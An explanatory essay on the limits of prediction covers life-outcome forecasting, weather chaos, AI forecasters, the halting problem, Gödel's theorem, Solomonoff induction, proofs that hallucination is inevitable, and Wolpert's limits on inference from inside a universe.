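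Even thousands of survey facts about a person can be of little use in predicting that person's future. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. The data came from a study of families with a child born in a large American city around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and later the children, visited homes and given the children psychological tests. By the time the children were nine, the dataset had 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families.

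Contestants had to predict six outcomes for when the child was 15. These were the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers released the outcomes for half the families as training data and used the rest for testing. They kept some of the test outcomes secret until the contest ended. In 2017, 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

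The best R² scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the squared error was 20% smaller than if the team had guessed the average for every child. The typical error was only about 11% smaller, since √0.8 is about 0.89. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or of something closely related. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and all the teams predicted poorly for the same few families.

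A low R² can make a model look less useful than it is. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that the contest's scores for yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare because some events were much rarer than others. For example, only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted. A model that correctly ruled out eviction for two-thirds of families and put the risk for the rest at 18% would have an R² of only 0.13, although a housing charity would find it very helpful. The best real entry scored about 0.05.

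Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions of grades had failed. They divide the average squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error comes from differences between children whose recorded data are identical. If two such children have grade averages of 2.0 and 4.0, the best prediction for both is 3.0, and the average squared error is 1. Learning error is the additional error when an algorithm misses that best prediction. If it predicts 2.5 for both children, the average squared error rises to 1.25.

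The interviews turned up several causes of irreducible error. Grades in the table run from 1.00 to 4.00.

| Child | What the data missed | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | He spent one term of online school in the basement, where he often played video games | 3.15 | 1.75 |
| Lola | An elderly neighbour got her ready for school, and relatives supported her and her mother | 3.04 | 3.75 |
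| Hennessey | She fought with her mother, but the survey's lowest option was "not very close" | 2.71 | 1.25 |

A longer survey could have included questions about Lola's neighbour and given Hennessey more options. But Charles moved to the basement after the last survey the contestants could use, so no question in it could have covered the move.

Longer surveys also make learning harder. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no answers, they would allow 2^12,942 combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. The contestants had grades for only 2,121 children. Data on more children would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error.

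Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy in most predictions of this kind, but their interviews don't show how much of the error was irreducible. The contest's scores are therefore not an upper limit, and predictions from other kinds of data may be more accurate. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that, for a group of people born in Britain in 1958, models could predict cognitive ability and education from essays about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments could. By contrast, *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* tried to predict individual lifespans from basic social and demographic data, and its best algorithm had an R² of 0.013.

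A teacher or social worker with the same information faces the same irreducible error. So although this error makes it impossible to know everyone's future, a machine could still predict better than people do.

### How errors grow in a weather forecast

Nobody has equations for family life. Meteorologists do have equations for the atmosphere, yet their forecasts of daily weather lose their value after about ten days. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small differences in its present state grow into large ones. In the simplest case,

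error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/T),

where T is the time in which errors double. A forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerable level, which takes T × log₂(tolerable error / starting error) days. Measuring today's weather ten times more accurately adds T × log₂ 10, or 3.32 × T. If errors double every 1.5 days, that is about 5 more days.

By this formula, each further tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy adds another 5 days. Forecasts could reach any date, though 60 extra days would require measurements a trillion times as accurate. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested in 1969 that the real limit may be stricter, because errors in small weather features can double faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the large ones. If the first tenfold improvement added 5 days and each later one added half as much as the one before, all possible improvements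 together would add no more than 10 days.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), looked for such a limit with the European weather centre's model. They ran sets of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and measured how long it took them to become as different as the weather on randomly chosen days. When the starting differences were as large as today's measurement errors, this took 10 to 12 days. When they were a tenth as large, it took 14 or 15 days. The growth closely followed the equation

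rate of change of ε = (aε + b) × (1 − ε),

where ε is the error as a share of its maximum. The term aε gives the exponential growth described above, and 1 − ε stops the growth at the maximum. The constant b represents errors that spread upwards from small features such as thunderstorms. Because of b, the error grows even when it starts at almost zero. If the equation holds, starting with an error of one ten-billionth of the maximum would add perhaps a few hours to the 15 days. The limit was shorter for smaller features, at less than three days for those under 200 kilometres across. The experiment covered only six starting dates, and its conclusion depends on the models being realistic.

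### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) questioned the two-week limit on weather forecasts. They ran GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each forecast with the weather that followed. They then calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, and repeated the process many times. The changes were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, but they cut the squared error of ten-day forecasts by 86% on average. In 61 cases, they adjusted the starting conditions to fit 32 days of weather, and the forecasts were useful for 27.5 days and still had some skill after 33.

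Vonich and Hakim concluded that large-scale weather is probably predictable for at least that long. But they found the starting conditions by using the weather they were trying to predict, and they have no way to find them in advance. Their changes to the starting conditions may also have made up for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting the measurements. To check this, they gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, another AI model. At four days, the error fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

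Their next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), gives more reason for doubt. In some experiments, they kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast's parameters to fit each ten-day period. This reduced the error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from changing the starting conditions. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the error came from the measurements. Adjusting the parameters separately for each day reduced the error by 87%, but a model with that much freedom may simply be fitting the answers. The researchers now say they are less certain that the 30-day result reveals a longer limit.

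In another test, the researchers accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts. Those changes reduced GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, so some of the correction does seem to carry over from one model to the other. The two-week limit is open to question, but nobody has beaten it with a real forecast of daily weather. Even a longer limit would apply to human forecasters as well as machines.

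### Better forecasts are not foreknowledge

AI systems have recently become very good at forecasting events such as elections and court rulings. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems were level with "superforecasters", the most accurate human forecasters, on its own set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal contest for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

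*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, explains that "level" here means statistically indistinguishable, and that such contests aren't strict head-to-head tests. The forecaster thinks AI systems lack the tacit knowledge people gain from living, but make up for it with research. For one question, Preseen's system read the Ethiopian electoral board's election results in Amharic. AI's performance on other kinds of question is less certain. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still consider AI worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

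These systems produce probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that one of them gave a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Many contests score such forecasts by the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the available evidence supports a 70% chance for each of many events. A forecaster who always says 70% will average a penalty of 0.21, and one who always says 50% will average 0.25. The first forecaster wins the contest but doesn't know which three in ten of the events won't happen.

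The same is true of profits from betting. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A bettor only has to judge the odds better than other people to make such a profit, and luck can help.

### The halting problem, step by step

Some problems have no method that solves every case, even when all the relevant information is available. In the halting problem, a program's text and input determine whether the program will ever stop, but Turing proved that no single method can tell for every program and input.

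Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a program stops on a given input. A program's text can itself serve as input, so we could use H to build another program, D. When D receives the text of a program P, it uses H to check whether P stops when given its own text. If H's answer is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", D stops. Now we give D its own text. If H's answer is "stops", D runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

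Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because of how it looks in a table.

| Program | Given the text of P1 | Given the text of P2 | Given the text of P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | stops | runs forever | stops |
| P2 | stops | runs forever | runs forever |
| P3 | runs forever | runs forever | stops |
| D | runs forever | stops | runs forever |

D does the opposite of every entry on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. It differs from P1 in the first column, from P2 in the second and from P3 in the third. If the table listed every program, D would be one of its rows, but D differs from every row.

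A trained model is also a program, so no training data can turn it into H. We can find examples of programs that stop by running them, but no amount of waiting confirms that a program never will. For example, a short program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it found one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it would stop, because Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists, is still unsettled. A person or an AI may settle it one day with an argument that works for this program alone.

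Real computers have limited memory, so in principle we could run a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would mean it was in a loop. But even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The halting problem therefore rules out knowing everything, and this applies to people too if a computer could in principle imitate human reasoning. A machine could still solve more cases than people can.

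### What Gödel's theorem implies

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and has proofs that a computer could check, then some true statements about numbers can't be proved from it. A version of this follows from the halting problem. Suppose such a set of axioms never proved a false statement about whether programs stop, and could prove every true statement of the form "this program never stops". We could then run any program while searching through all possible proofs. Eventually the program would stop or we would find a proof that it never stops, and we would have solved the halting problem. Since that is impossible, some true statements of this form can't be proved from the axioms.

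A learner that accepts only what it can prove from fixed axioms will therefore miss some mathematical truths, however long it trains. This applies to AI systems that write proofs in Lean and to human mathematicians who use the same axioms. We can prove any one of the missed truths by adding a stronger axiom, but the larger set will still miss others, and we need some other reason to trust the new axiom. The theorem doesn't apply to facts about the world, such as birthdays or the weather.

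People know that Gödel's unprovable statement is true only if they know the axioms are consistent, and for a complicated system they may not. A machine can go just as far, because the axioms are enough to prove "if these axioms are consistent, this statement is true". This is an objection to the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that Gödel's theorem shows human minds can do what no computer can, since people can see that the statement is true.

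### An ideal learner that nobody can run

Solomonoff induction, the ideal method that weights every program by its length, comes closest to a perfect way of learning from examples. If a program generates a sequence of zeros and ones, the method eventually predicts the next digit correctly and with near certainty.

That strength is also why no program can compute the method's predictions exactly. If one could, we could write a program that repeatedly works out which digit the method considers less likely to come next and prints that digit. Because a program generates this sequence, the method should eventually learn to predict it. But every digit goes against the method's prediction, so the method never learns the sequence, which is a contradiction.

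In practice, the difficulty comes from programs that are still running. Suppose the programs that have so far reproduced the data have a total weight of 0.003 for 1 as the next digit and 0.001 for 0, which gives a 75% chance of 1. A ten-bit program that is still running has a weight of 2^(−10), or about 0.001. If it later reproduces the data and continues with 0, the chance of 1 falls to 60%, and if it continues with 1, the chance rises to 80%. If it never produces anything, the chance stays at 75%. Knowing which will happen would require solving the halting problem.

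Every learner people can build, and probably every human brain, therefore approximates this ideal. Even the ideal learner would not know the result of a fair coin toss in advance or the text of a play that left no trace.

### Does this make hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, apply a diagonal argument to language models. They assume that every question has exactly one correct answer, which some program could calculate, and count any other output as a hallucination. They list all the models in some class, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂, …, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂, …. They then choose the correct answers so that the answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s, the answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on, which makes every model in the list wrong on at least one question.

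The result becomes stronger if the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, because every model is then wrong on infinitely many questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that real language models will inevitably hallucinate if people use them to solve problems of every kind. Kalai and Vempala instead derive a rate of false statements from facts that appear only once in the training text.

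The proof is sound, but it shows less than the title suggests. Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers after seeing the models' outputs. If a model answers that Paris is the capital of France, they can define a world in which another answer is correct. So every model fails in some possible world, but we can't infer from this how often it fails in ours.

The definition of hallucination matters even more. Each question has only one correct answer, and any other reply counts as a hallucination, even "I don't know." In ordinary usage, declining to answer is not a hallucination. For example, a program could avoid saying anything false about the halting problem by running other programs for a million steps, reporting the ones that stop, and replying "I don't know" about the rest. The proof rules out a model that answers every possible question correctly, but not one that admits when it doesn't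 know. It applies equally to people if a program could in principle reproduce their answers.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes the further reply that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. A model that was wrong only on questions 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make infinitely many mistakes, but only seven in the first million questions.

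### Predicting a universe from inside it

In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in the universe and all the forces at work, and could calculate the entire future from them. Chaos makes this hopeless in practice, and quantum physics may make it impossible. David Wolpert, who also proved the no-free-lunch theorem, showed in *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) that no device inside a universe can infer everything about it. His proof does not depend on chaos or quantum physics.

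Wolpert's definition of an inference device covers anything that observes, predicts or remembers. Someone sets the device up in a particular way, and it then gives a yes-or-no answer to a question about the universe. One of his examples is a scientist who programs a computer to simulate the future and reads off the result. The computer, the scientist's brain and the answer are all part of the universe the question is about.

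Suppose a machine has to answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it says yes, it is wrong because its answer was not no. If it says no, it is also wrong, because its answer was no and the correct reply was therefore yes. Someone watching might predict the machine's answer, but the machine itself cannot give a correct one.

More computing power would not remove these limits, and neither would different laws of physics. Wolpert notes that his results would apply even to an oracle, a hypothetical device that can solve problems no computer can, such as the halting problem. According to *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), they would also hold in a universe where signals could travel faster than light.

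This is the strictest of the limits, since it would remain even for a learner with perfect records, perfect measurements and unlimited computation. It also matters least in everyday life, because people rarely need a machine to answer trick questions about its own answers. A related problem arises when a forecast affects what it predicts. If traders trust a public forecast that a share price will fall tomorrow, they may sell today and cause the fall a day early. Forecasters can sometimes allow for such reactions or keep a forecast private. Wolpert's result allows no such workaround, and it applies to people too, so the person who correctly predicted the machine's answer would fail if asked the same question.
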